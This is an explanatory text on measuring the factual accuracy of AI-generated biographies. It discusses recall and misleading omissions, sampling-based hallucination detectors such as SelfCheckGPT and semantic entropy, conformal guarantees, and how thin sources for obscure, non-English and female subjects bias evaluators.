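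A biography can also be consistent with a listed fact without stating it. If the list records that a scientist won a prize and the biography never mentions it, the two texts do not conflict. A judge that took "consistent" literally would accept the pair, and a one-sentence biography could then score close to 100%. A judge that required the biography to confirm the fact would reject the pair. To measure recall, the judge should therefore choose among three verdicts: the biography states the fact, contradicts it or omits it. Recall is the share of listed facts the biography states, and the share it contradicts shows how often it gets a listed fact wrong.

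### Who decides what belongs

A list of expected facts reflects somebody's judgement about what matters in a life. In Zhu's benchmark, much of that judgement lies in the choice of categories, which include education, party positions, career and relatives. The lists record when a minister took and left office but not what she did there, so a biography could have perfect recall without mentioning any laws, scandals or achievements.

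Using an encyclopedia article as the list is convenient, but it would let the article's editors decide which facts count. Repeating their omissions would not lower a model's score, and Zhu notes that Wikipedia has systematic gaps, especially for officials outside the United States. Lists drawn from several models' answers have a similar weakness, because the models learned from much the same text.

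Asking people does not settle the matter either. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two annotators judged whether claims were relevant to the prompt. Under their rules, any fact about a person's life, family, education, career, work or legacy was relevant, yet they agreed on only 84% of the claims (kappa 0.54). They would probably have disagreed more about which facts a biography must contain, since a fact can be relevant without being essential.

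Research on summaries has used such disagreement to weight facts. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) had several people summarise the same material and weighted each piece of information by the number of people who included it. For Vornholt, five people might each write a short life from the same sources. If all five mention her catalogue of Icelandic mosses and one mentions her school, the catalogue gets a weight of 5 and the school 1. Omitting the catalogue would then lower a biography's weighted recall much more than omitting the school. The method is expensive, and the weights depend on the five writers' interests, since a botanist and a local historian would choose different facts.

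A version that takes less work uses a list of perhaps five essential facts per person. Two people write their lists independently, then reconcile them before seeing any generated text. The evaluator can report how many biographies contain all five facts, along with the biographies' precision. For Mary I, one of the five would surely be how she came to the throne.

### When an omission misleads

Some omissions leave a reader with a false belief even though every claim in the text has support. Suppose the encyclopedia reports that a court charged Vornholt with fraud in 1951 and acquitted her in 1952, and both facts are among the twenty on the reference list. Of three biographies that contain only listed facts, one includes all twenty, another leaves out both the charge and the acquittal, and the third mentions the charge but not the acquittal.

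| Biography | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge and acquittal | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Charge only | 100% | 95% | 0.97 |
| Neither | 100% | 90% | 0.95 |

Only the biography that mentions the charge but not the acquittal would harm Vornholt, yet it scores higher than the one that mentions neither. The charge counts as a supported fact, and the missing acquittal lowers the score no more than any other omission. Giving legal matters extra weight would not change the order, because the charge would gain weight too.

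The FActScore study partly addressed this problem by instructing its human annotators to count half-truths as Not-supported, as in the example of Elizabeth Taylor's divorce from Richard Burton. An automatic verifier is less likely to apply such a rule. It receives the claim that a court charged Vornholt with fraud and finds a passage that confirms it, but nothing prompts it to check whether the rest of the biography mentions the outcome. Min and colleagues warn that their measure may not suit human-written text with intentional or implicit deception, but an AI-generated biography can mislead readers in the same way without any intent to deceive.

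A better test would treat certain facts as pairs. If a biography mentions a charge, it must also mention the outcome where the source gives one. The same applies to a dismissal that a court later overturned or an accusation that a newspaper withdrew. When the second fact is missing, the evaluator should mark the first as misleading and give it no credit. A biography that mentions neither would not fail the test, because leaving out an old charge may be reasonable.

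To detect that a biography mentions a criminal charge but omits the outcome, a verifier must see the whole biography and enough of the source to find that outcome. If it sees only the five short passages that best match the word "charged", all of them may come from reports of the arrest. The source must also be more recent than the outcome, because an older one could confirm the charge without mentioning a later acquittal. Evaluators should search specifically for the outcome whenever a biography mentions an arrest, a charge or an investigation, and a person should review any case where the search finds none.

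## Detecting errors by sampling the model repeatedly

Sampling methods check a biography against repeated answers from the model that wrote it, rather than against outside evidence. The premise is that the model repeats well-learned facts in nearly every answer but fills gaps in its knowledge with a different guess each time.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because Messi probably appeared many times in its training text. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, so which one appears depends on chance. The companies that run the models do not always release these probabilities, so comparing repeated answers is a substitute for reading them directly.

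*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) reports support for the premise on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. None contains biographies, and repeated biographies of the same person can also differ because they cover different parts of the person's life.

### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

In SelfCheckGPT, the model first writes a main biography at temperature 0, a setting that favours the most likely words. It then writes 20 samples at temperature 1, which makes its word choices more random. Each sentence of the main biography gets a score, normally between 0 (consistent with the samples) and 1 (probably invented). Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to calculate the score.

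| Variant | How it compares a sentence with the samples |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | Measures how close the sentence is in meaning to the most similar sentence in each sample |
| Question answering | Writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and counts how often the samples lead to a different answer |
| n-gram | Counts words across all the samples and, in its best version, scores the sentence by its rarest word |
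| Entailment | Uses a small model, trained to recognise whether one text implies or contradicts another, to estimate the chance of a contradiction |
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence |

For the prompt variant, the score is

*S* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) ÷ *n*

where *n* is the number of samples and *x* is 0 if the judging model answers "Yes", 1 if it answers "No" and 0.5 if it answers anything else.

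The same formula works for a single claim. Suppose the main biography wrongly gives 1978 as the year of Edda Vornholt's death, and the model writes five samples.

| Sample | Year of death in the sample | Does it support 1978? | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1982 | No | 1 |
| 2 | 1978 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Not mentioned | No | 1 |
| 4 | 1969 | No | 1 |
| 5 | 1987 | No | 1 |

The score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, so the claim looks doubtful. The samples do not show that 1987 is the right year, because each of the four years appears only once.

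Sample 3 counts against the claim as much as the samples with a different year do. The entailment variant handles such gaps differently. For each sample it calculates

probability of contradiction = exp(*c*) ÷ [exp(*c*) + exp(*e*)]

and then averages the results. Here *c* and *e* are the entailment model's raw scores for "contradicts" and "implies". The formula ignores the model's third option, "neutral", which would be the right one for sample 3. That sample's contribution would therefore depend on which of two weak scores happened to be higher.

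### Results on 238 passages

Manakul and colleagues randomly chose 238 subjects from WikiBio, a collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles. They drew only from the 20% with the longest paragraphs, to avoid very obscure subjects. Most of the subjects were people. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each subject and had the passages' 1,908 sentences labelled by hand.

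| Label | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major inaccurate (entirely invented) | 761 | 39.9% |
| Minor inaccurate (partly wrong but about the subject) | 631 | 33.1% |
| Accurate | 516 | 27.0% |

Of the sentences, 73% received one of the two inaccurate labels and were counted as non-factual. In 32 passages, every sentence was entirely invented. Two annotators both labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement on whether a sentence was factual had a kappa of 0.75. Where they disagreed, the harsher label was used.

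The first two columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve, in per cent, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are correctly flagged, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the detector. Random flagging would score the share of sentences in the data that should be flagged, so the baselines are 73 and 27. The last column shows how well a passage's average score correlates with its human labels, where 100 would be perfect.

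| Method | Finding non-factual sentences | Finding factual sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's own word probabilities | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Word probabilities from another model, LLaMA 30B | 75.4 | 41.3 | 21.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, n-gram (single words) | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
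| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
| Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples, prompt | 93.6 | 73.1 | 85.9 |

The prompt and entailment variants clearly did better than GPT-3's own probabilities. However, the 93.4 is high partly because most of the sentences were wrong. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong sentences and 20% of right ones. If 73% of the sentences are wrong, 92% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are wrong, which is closer to what one might expect of a recent model, 17% of its flags are correct.

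For the last row, Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely improved detection of non-factual sentences overall, but it raised the score from 53.2 to 65.3 on a harder task, finding entirely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. In such passages the model has learned something about the person, and an editor has to separate accurate sentences from inaccurate ones.

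A single paragraph cannot support a true sentence about something covered only elsewhere in the article, which limits its use as a reference. But in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on the same sentences and also found only a modest advantage. Their retrieval method scored 92.3 for non-factual sentences and 70.2 for factual ones, compared with 91.2 and 68.4 for the prompt variant run with the same model.

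The prompt variant requires many questions. A passage has eight sentences on average, so comparing each with 20 samples takes 160. With only four samples, the correlation for passages fell from 78.3 to 76.5, so 32 questions would probably be enough for most users.

### The contrary result from FActScore

Min and colleagues tested a version of SelfCheckGPT on claims from the FActScore study. Inst-LLaMA judged each claim against each sample, and the majority verdict determined whether the claim was labeled as supported. The table compares this method's F1 scores for finding unsupported claims with those of the same verifier using retrieved Wikipedia passages.

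| Method | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, no evidence | 61.2 | 52.2 |
| Samples | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Wikipedia passages | 78.7 | 61.9 |
| Calling every claim unsupported | 71.4 | 58.3 |

Retrieval scored about 13 points higher than sampling for both models. Even rejecting every claim unread would have had a higher F1 than sampling, partly because rejecting everything finds all the unsupported claims. But on ChatGPT's biographies, using the samples as evidence also worked less well than using no evidence.

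Both studies used text from the same version of GPT-3, which Min and colleagues call InstructGPT, so the model cannot explain the difference in their results. Min and colleagues suggest that the earlier data, from Manakul and colleagues, contained better-known people. This is plausible, since Manakul and colleagues avoided very obscure subjects, while the FActScore sample gave equal weight to each level of fame.

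The choice of judge may also have contributed to the gap. *SelfCheckGPT*'s good results came with ChatGPT as the judge, and Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA and a weaker version of GPT-3 could not assess consistency from such prompts. Inst-LLaMA has extra training in following instructions, but it is still a small model, and a better judge might have narrowed the gap.

### Semantic entropy

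Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, try to detect a narrower class of errors, which they call confabulations. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model might have answered differently with another random seed. The method first groups answers by meaning, because a program that compared words would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. It then measures entropy, which is low when the answers agree and high when they are spread out.

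Biographies raise a further difficulty. If the model rewrites a sentence, it may describe the person's family one time and her profession the next, even if it would get both right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer, without giving away the specific facts.
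3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. An entailment model groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning. Two of them belong together if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other.
5. The program calculates the entropy for each question and averages it over the six questions.

If *p* is the share of the four items in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups. Suppose that one question is "When did Edda Vornholt die?" and the new answers are 1982, 1978 and 1987. Together with the original claim, they form one group of two and two groups of one:

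entropy = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 1.04

The result is 0 if all four items agree and 1.39 if they all differ. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

They say the questions are the main source of errors. A vague question, such as "What happened late in Vornholt's life?", could produce answers about an illness, a prize and a move to Oslo. The entropy would be high even if the model gave the same year of death every time.

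To test the method, the researchers built a dataset called FactualBio. They chose 21 people from WikiBio who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere, and had GPT-4 write their biographies. They judged 45 of the 150 claims in these biographies to be wrong. The method needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for this small dataset.

Semantic entropy separated right from wrong claims better than two simpler methods. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), first showed GPT-4 the new answers and then asked the same question ten times. Once the most doubtful fifth of the claims were removed, P(True) was slightly better at picking out the correct claims among the rest. The study did not compare semantic entropy with SelfCheckGPT on these biographies, and 45 errors about 21 people would be too few to detect a small difference between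 them.

The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.790, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This figure is an average over short questions and sums answered by other models, so it does not measure performance on biographies.

### Later scores

Many newer methods score a claim by the share of samples that imply it. *IUQ* (2026) adjusts this share to account for doubtful claims earlier in the same text, on the grounds that a model builds on its own mistakes. The adjustment may improve scores little for biographies, because when Zhao and colleagues planted errors in the first sentence, the precision of the rest hardly changed.

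*AGSC* (2026) gives a whole biography one score. It groups the text into themes and gives the dominant themes more weight. Its test covers 500 people, with five biographies each. The score can help an editor choose which biographies to check first, but not which claims to delete. A single invented criminal conviction in a long account of someone's career would barely change the score.

*Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses questions about people who do not exist. These questions are useful because any biography a model writes in response must be invented. However, they cannot be used to test whether a method wrongly flags true claims about real people.

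*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a module that needs little compute and counts words in the samples, much like SelfCheckGPT's n-gram variant. It also adds up the counts of words with very similar meanings, so that "film" can support "movie". In a biography, the module might also treat neighbouring years or towns as similar, even when the difference between them is the error.

Instead of sampling repeatedly, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity and found that it beat both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. They tested short factual and exam questions in five languages, not biographies. The classifier requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled answers, and it did badly in other languages when trained only on English examples. Farquhar and colleagues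 also found that a similar classifier got worse when the questions differed from its training data. Sampling remains the practical choice for models that users can reach only through a company's service.

### From a score to a guarantee

A score of 0.8 does not mean a claim has an 80% chance of being false. Converting scores into probabilities or guarantees requires biographies whose claims someone has already checked.

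*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses such biographies to decide how many doubtful claims to remove from new ones. It applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases. The user chooses an error rate α, and the method is designed so that all the remaining claims in a new biography are correct with probability at least 1 − α.

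Suppose somebody has checked nine biographies and found at least one wrong claim in each, and the model has written five samples for each biography. For each biography, the program counts how many samples contain each wrong claim and records the highest count. From lowest to highest, the nine recorded counts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

With *n* checked biographies, the threshold is the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The program keeps only the claims that appear in more samples than the threshold.

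| Promise | Position in the list | Threshold | Claims kept in a new biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct in 70% of biographies | 7th | 3 | Those in at least four samples |
| All correct in 80% of biographies | 8th | 4 | Those in all five samples |
| All correct in 90% of biographies | 9th | 5 | None |

Meeting the 90% guarantee means removing every claim, because a single checked biography has a wrong claim that appears in all five samples. The resulting empty biography satisfies the guarantee because it contains no wrong claims.

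The method works because the new biography is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so its worst number has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth of the nine. Mohri and Hashimoto show that, if no scores tie, the chance exceeds the target by at most 1 ÷ (*n* + 1).

Requiring a certain level of precision is less demanding than requiring a text without errors. A variant of the method guarantees that, in at least 80% of biographies, at least a chosen share of the remaining claims, such as 90%, will be correct. Mohri and Hashimoto found that, in practice, allowing some errors preserved few additional claims.

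Their test used GPT-4's biographies of 50 people from the FActScore data. They labelled the claims themselves with the help of Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors. Filtering claims by how often they appeared in five samples raised this to about 80%, but removed roughly half the claims. The biography of Zamfir Arbore, for instance, kept his dates, his political activism and his origins in Bessarabia, but lost his party membership and his work as a historian.

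The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The new biographies must be like the checked ones. A threshold from well-known people does not carry over to obscure ones, or from one model to its successor.
- The labels must be right. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, which builds the filtering into the writing process, tests it on 682 people with labels from GPT-5.4, which sees the Wikipedia article. Any guarantee based on those labels concerns what GPT-5.4 accepts.
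- The final rewriting must not change anything. Mohri and Hashimoto have GPT-4 turn the remaining claims back into prose, and the guarantee fails if it adds a claim on the way.
- The promise is an average. It covers many possible sets of checked biographies, and when Mohri and Hashimoto set thresholds from random halves of their data, the share of error-free biographies varied with a standard deviation of about nine points.

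The average also combines famous people with everyone else. If three quarters of the requests concern famous people and 93% of their filtered biographies are free of errors, the overall rate reaches 80% even if only 41% of the other filtered biographies are error-free.

### Guarantees for groups of people

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, measured this problem on biographies of 8,541 people who appear in or alongside questions that users had asked Google. They sorted the people into 77 overlapping groups by Wikidata attributes, such as sex, and by pairs of attributes. Two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, wrote the biographies, and an automatic evaluator labelled the claims.

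A score is calibrated if it matches the share of claims with that score that are correct. For example, 70% of the claims scored 0.7 should be correct. Liu and Wu report the average squared gap between the score and the share of correct claims. The table shows the square root of each of their figures for Llama, which gives a typical gap in percentage points. The raw score is the share of samples that contain the claim.

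| Score | Gap for everyone | Gap in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of samples | 57 | 65 |
| After ordinary calibration | 1.5 | 24 |
| After calibration with group information | 1.2 | 8 |

The raw share can't be used as a probability, even if it ranks claims sensibly. Ordinary calibration fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. It worked almost perfectly on average, but in the worst group a stated probability of 70% could mean an actual probability of 46% or 94%. Group calibration adds a correction for each group a person belongs to, which reduced the worst gap to a third of its size and slightly improved the overall result.

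Liu and Wu found a similar pattern when they removed claims to obtain error-free biographies. The overall rate of error-free biographies was close to the target, but the average gap between each group's rate and the target reached about ten percentage points in some tests. Using group information reduced this gap, though less sharply than it reduced calibration errors.

These corrections work only for predefined groups with enough checked biographies. Grouping subjects by fame would be an obvious choice, since precision fell sharply for rarer subjects in the FActScore study.

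### Errors that every sample repeats

Let *p* be the chance that a new biography from the model supports a claim. If the judge makes no mistakes, the prompt variant's score is 1 − *p* on average. More samples only make the estimate of *p* more precise. If *p* is 50%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five samples and 11 with 20. Even a precise estimate doesn't show whether the claim is true, because a model can repeat a false claim in most samples.

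Farquhar and colleagues do not try to detect errors that a model repeats every time, for instance because it learned a common misconception. They acknowledge that semantic entropy does not help with these. They argue that arbitrary errors, which vary between samples, are still a large part of the problem, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can in principle detect both kinds.

Min and colleagues' sampling check failed to catch the false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh was Nigerian, which their verifier had also accepted when given Wikipedia passages. The samples may all have repeated a guess based on his name, or some may not have and the verifier accepted the claim anyway, as it had with the passages. Either way, more samples would not have helped. Guesses based on a name, place or period are a particular danger in biographies because they are plausible and the model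 will tend to repeat them.

Samples can also agree because the temperature is low, which makes the model give nearly the same text each time, including its mistakes. Min and colleagues could not apply the method to PerplexityAI because its answers hardly varied.

### True details that samples rarely mention

Repeated sampling can also flag correct claims as errors because they rarely appear in the samples. Suppose that Vornholt wrote her book in Danish, but the model's biographies almost always give the language as German because she was a German botanist. Her doctorate appears in one biography out of five, always with the correct year.

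| Claim | Correct? | Samples that support it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| She wrote her book in German | No | 95% | 0.05 |
| She died in 1978 | No | 20% | 0.8 |
| She took her doctorate in 1929 | Yes | 20% | 0.8 |

Any threshold that removes the wrong year of death also removes the doctorate but keeps the mistake about the language. Filtering by frequency therefore favours the facts that a model always includes, which are often the easiest for a reader to find elsewhere.

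If the model is asked repeatedly "When did Edda Vornholt take her doctorate?", it has to give a year each time, and its answers should agree. Direct questions, which semantic entropy uses, are therefore a good way to keep correct but unusual details like this one from being rejected. They wouldn't catch the error about the language of her book, because the model would probably answer "German" every time. Only an outside source could correct that.

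## Scoring people about whom little is written

In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. A model probably makes more mistakes about people who rarely appear in its training text. But an evaluator also finds less evidence for the true claims about them, and the score alone does not show how much each effect contributes to the drop.

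### Separating the two effects

Let *t* be the share of a biography's claims that are true, *s* the chance that the evaluator finds support for a true claim, and *f* the chance that it finds support for a false one. The measured precision is then

*m* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*).

Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true for both a famous botanist and Edda Vornholt. Suppose also that the evaluator wrongly accepts 5% of false claims. If the evaluator finds support for 95% of the true claims about the botanist, her biography scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77%. If it finds support for only half of the true claims about Vornholt, hers scores 41%, even though the model is equally accurate about both women.

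Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

*t* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

For Vornholt, that is 0.36 ÷ 0.45, which gives the correct 80%. Using the famous botanist's *s* of 95% instead would give 40%, because true claims that the encyclopedia doesn't support would be counted as the model's errors. Each band of popularity therefore needs its own estimate of *s*. It also needs its own estimate of *f*, although it is harder to predict whether *f* will be higher or lower for obscure people. The verifier has fewer pages to misread for an obscure person, but a larger share of the pages that a search returns may be about namesakes.

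Estimating *s* and *f* requires checking a sample of claims from each band much more thoroughly than the evaluator does. The share of true claims that the evaluator accepted is *s*, and the share of false claims it accepted is *f*.

The correction becomes less reliable as *s* falls. A one-point error in the measured precision changes the corrected figure by 1.1 points when *s* is 95% and by 2.2 points when *s* is 50%. Errors in *s* can distort the result more. If the researcher estimates Vornholt's *s* at 60% instead of 50%, the corrected precision is 65%. An estimate of 40% gives 103%, which is impossible. If *s* and *f* are equal, the score contains no information about accuracy.

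### The audit of 30 claims

Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 of ChatGPT's claims about people in the two rarest bands, all unsupported by Wikipedia, and confirmed three. They concluded that Wikipedia mentions most of the important information available elsewhere on the web.

With three true claims in a sample of 30, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of true claims runs from about 2% to 27%. If the real share were 27%, a sample of 30 would contain three or fewer true claims only about one time in 40. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either way would take roughly 400 claims, and more if many came from the same biographies.

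The table applies the audit to ChatGPT's biographies of the most obscure people, in which 16% of claims were supported. It assumes that all the supported claims were true and treats the other 84% as unsupported, although annotators had marked some of them irrelevant.

| Share of unsupported claims that are true | ChatGPT's corrected precision | True claims that Wikipedia supported (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
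| 2% | 18% | 90% |
| 10% | 24% | 66% |
| 27% | 39% | 41% |

Even the highest corrected figure is far below the 80% for famous people, so most of the drop in score was probably due to ChatGPT's mistakes. But the middle row also implies that about a third of the true claims had no support in Wikipedia. These gaps had little effect on the score in 2023 because ChatGPT made so few true claims about obscure people, but they lower the score more as models improve. If 90% of a newer model's claims were true and *s* were still 66%, the model would score 59%, which is 31 points too low.

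The audit may also understate those gaps. A web search cannot confirm a true claim that no web page mentions, and everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page.

### Biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali

For *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Kim, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) chose 32 people per language, ranging from internationally popular figures to little-known local ones, and had native speakers check the claims in models' biographies of them against the whole internet. An automatic evaluator checked the same claims against eight passages from the person's Wikipedia article in that language, and then against Google results. The table shows the results for biographies by Gemini Pro 1.0, an early Google model that also served as the verifier. Its *s* and *f* columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

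| Language | Source | *s* | *f* | Measured precision | True share, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Wikipedia | 73% | 18% | 63% | 83% |
| Spanish | Web | 89% | 45% | 82% | 83% |
| Arabic | Wikipedia | 75% | 15% | 56% | 69% |
| Arabic | Web | 88% | 37% | 72% | 69% |
| Bengali | Wikipedia | 53% | 3% | 44% | 82% |
| Bengali | Web | 88% | 19% | 76% | 82% |

The Spanish and Bengali biographies were about equally accurate, but the Bengali ones scored 19 points lower when the evaluator used Wikipedia. Correcting the Bengali score with the Spanish values of *s* and *f* would give 48% instead of 82%.

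Searching the web raised *s* to almost 90% in every language, but it also made the evaluator accept many more false claims. The Spanish web score is almost exactly right only because the evaluator wrongly rejected nearly as many true claims as it wrongly accepted false ones. The difference between two models' scores is the difference in their accuracy multiplied by *s* − *f*. If one model were ten points more accurate than another, their Spanish scores would differ by about 5.5 points with Wikipedia and 4.4 with the web. In Bengali, the difference would be 4.9 points with Wikipedia and 6.9 with the web. By this standard the web was the better source only in Bengali, where Wikipedia has the largest gaps.

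The native speakers found about 97% of the claims in GPT-4's biographies true in both Spanish and Bengali, but the automated Wikipedia-based evaluator scored them at 73% in Spanish and 53% in Bengali. When people checked the claims using only the Wikipedia article, they found support for 88% in Spanish and 61% in Bengali. The underestimate therefore came mostly from the article in Bengali and mostly from the evaluator in Spanish. This split is rough, because the evaluator's Bengali score rose to 63.5%, slightly above the 61% that people found, when it received 20 passages instead of eight.

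Kim and colleagues calculated precision from the relevant biographies only, so the 97% does not mean that GPT-4 served Bengali readers as well as Spanish ones. In a larger set of 100 biographies per language, GPT-4 declined 27% of the Spanish prompts and only 3% of the Bengali ones, but 29% of its Bengali biographies were irrelevant, compared with 1% in Spanish.

They also found that the best edition of Wikipedia depends on where a person is known. Spanish and Arabic Wikipedia were better than the English edition for popular local figures, while English Wikipedia was better for little-known international ones. For people from the Bengali-speaking world, English Wikipedia was better than the Bengali edition but still less reliable than it was for international figures. These comparisons are tentative because there were only 32 people per language, divided among four groups.

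*Multi-FAct* links such gaps to article length. Its researchers took biographies that human annotators had already scored and checked them against translated articles from other editions of Wikipedia. The error in the estimated score grew steadily as the articles got shorter. Even for subjects chosen because their Swahili articles were long, those articles averaged 866 words after translation, compared with 5,003 for the English ones.

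Combining articles from several languages reduced the error. With several Asian languages together, the error was about 20 points, less than with any one of them. With several European languages, or all the non-English editions in the study, it was close to zero. This does not help when a person has only one short article.

The same study also shows how to isolate the model's mistakes by keeping the people and the source fixed. Several models wrote about the heads of state or government in office in 2015, and the evaluator translated every text and checked it against English Wikipedia. In Bengali, GPT-3.5 scored 12% and GPT-4 scored 58%. Missing coverage can hardly explain that difference, since both models wrote about the same leaders. GPT-4 scored 62% in English but 49% in Chinese and Korean. That gap is harder to attribute to the model's mistakes, because the Chinese and Korean texts may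 have included true details that English Wikipedia leaves out.

### People without a Wikipedia page

For *WildHallucinations* (2024), Zhao, Goyal and colleagues collected 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real conversations with chatbots. Of these, 52% had no Wikipedia page. They saved up to ten Google results for each name, asked 15 models for a paragraph about it, and checked the claims against the saved pages.

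Eight of the models were compared on names with and without a Wikipedia page, and all eight scored lower on those without, including two that could search the web while writing. The comparison used a strict score, which gives a text 1 if every claim has support and 0 if any claim lacks it or the model declines to answer.

A small loss of coverage could greatly lower such a score even if the model makes no mistakes. A typical answer by GPT-4o contained about 27 claims. Suppose all 27 are true and the evaluator finds support for each one independently. A quarter of such answers would get a 1 if *s* were 95%, but only 6% would if *s* were 90%.

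The researchers reviewed the claims marked unsupported in three models' answers about 50 of the names and found that 19% to 27% were not real mistakes. The evaluator had either failed to retrieve the evidence or misjudged it. The shares were similar for the three models, so *WildHallucinations* treats comparisons between models as roughly fair. The review did not separate names with a Wikipedia page from names without one, so it does not show whether comparing those two groups is fair. Models may well know less about people without a page, but the study does not show how much less.

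People were also among the hardest subjects for most of the models. Mistral-7B had an ordinary precision of 59% on people and 75% overall, while GPT-4o had 88% on people and 92% overall.

The benchmark leaves out the most obscure cases. The researchers removed names with several meanings and names for which no usable web page remained after cleaning. A private person such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, before the press reported on his complaint, would probably have been removed.

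### Women's biographies

Fan and Gardent (2022) wrote full-length English biographies with a program that retrieved evidence from the web. According to Song and colleagues, Fan and Gardent found women's lives difficult to write about because little evidence was available. A shortage of evidence also makes biographies harder to evaluate. If *s* is lower for women than for men, a model that is equally accurate about both will score lower on women.

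Sometimes the evidence exists in another language. Song and colleagues collected 300 pairs of Wikipedia articles about women, in which the English articles averaged 31 claims and the French, Chinese or Azerbaijani ones averaged 89. They looked for women whose non-English articles were longer, so this gap is not typical. It also does not measure a gender gap, because there was no matching group of men. It does show how much an evaluator can miss by using only English Wikipedia.

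Some kinds of facts are more likely to be missing than others. *Locating information gaps and narrative inconsistencies* (2024) compares biographies across language editions of Wikipedia. It found large differences in the facts they cover and more emphasis on negative facts in the Russian edition. The value of *s* may therefore differ between an award and a scandal even for the same person, and a single correction for the whole biography would hide that difference.

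### Little-known politicians

PolitNuggets, Zhu's benchmark of facts missing from politicians' Wikipedia articles, shows how much evidence a persistent search can find. From memory, Grok-4-Fast had an F1 of 0.22 for American politicians and 0.19 for those from other countries. With web search, its F1 rose to 0.77 and 0.71. Giving it the Wikipedia article at the start barely changed these scores, but reduced the search steps it needed per politician from about 14.5 to 11.

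A run on the Norwegian politician Erik Solheim shows why a single search is often not enough. The first round, which prioritised Norwegian Wikipedia and official sites, established his main posts but not his schooling or what he did from 1985 to 1987. Further queries in Norwegian found a Norwegian encyclopedia entry that listed his work for a disability organisation in those years. A search that included Bislett, the part of Oslo where he grew up, then led to a newspaper fact box with the names of his first two schools. An evaluator that ran one English query per claim would probably have marked several of these facts unsupported.

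Most of the systems did worse on politicians from outside the United States. Grok's F1 was 5.6 points lower for them when it started with the Wikipedia article (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 9.6). The largest gap in Zhu's tables was 9.9 points, a relative drop of 19%, for the smaller Qwen model. The paper's introduction gives a relative drop of up to about 40%, but these tables do not support that figure. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on politicians from other countries when it had the article, but the difference was not statistically significant.

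Zhu attributes the gap partly to a shortage of English sources and partly to the difficulty of reading foreign ones. Models that lost more accuracy on non-English passages also did worse on politicians from other countries, but this comparison covered only four models. So *s* can be low even when the search results include the right page.

### What to do when sources are thin

The easiest way to find more sources is to search in the languages of the places where the person lived and worked, using local spellings of the name. A native speaker should check some of the verdicts, since the verifier may be less accurate in those languages.

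Archives and official records can settle claims that the web does not cover. A complete register of doctorates from the University of Kiel would settle whether Edda Vornholt took her degree there. Such a record raises *s* and lowers *f* for one kind of claim. Many records are not online, and writing to an archive about every claim would take far too long. Checking a random sample of claims in each popularity band is more practical, and the results can be used to estimate *s* and *f* for the rest.

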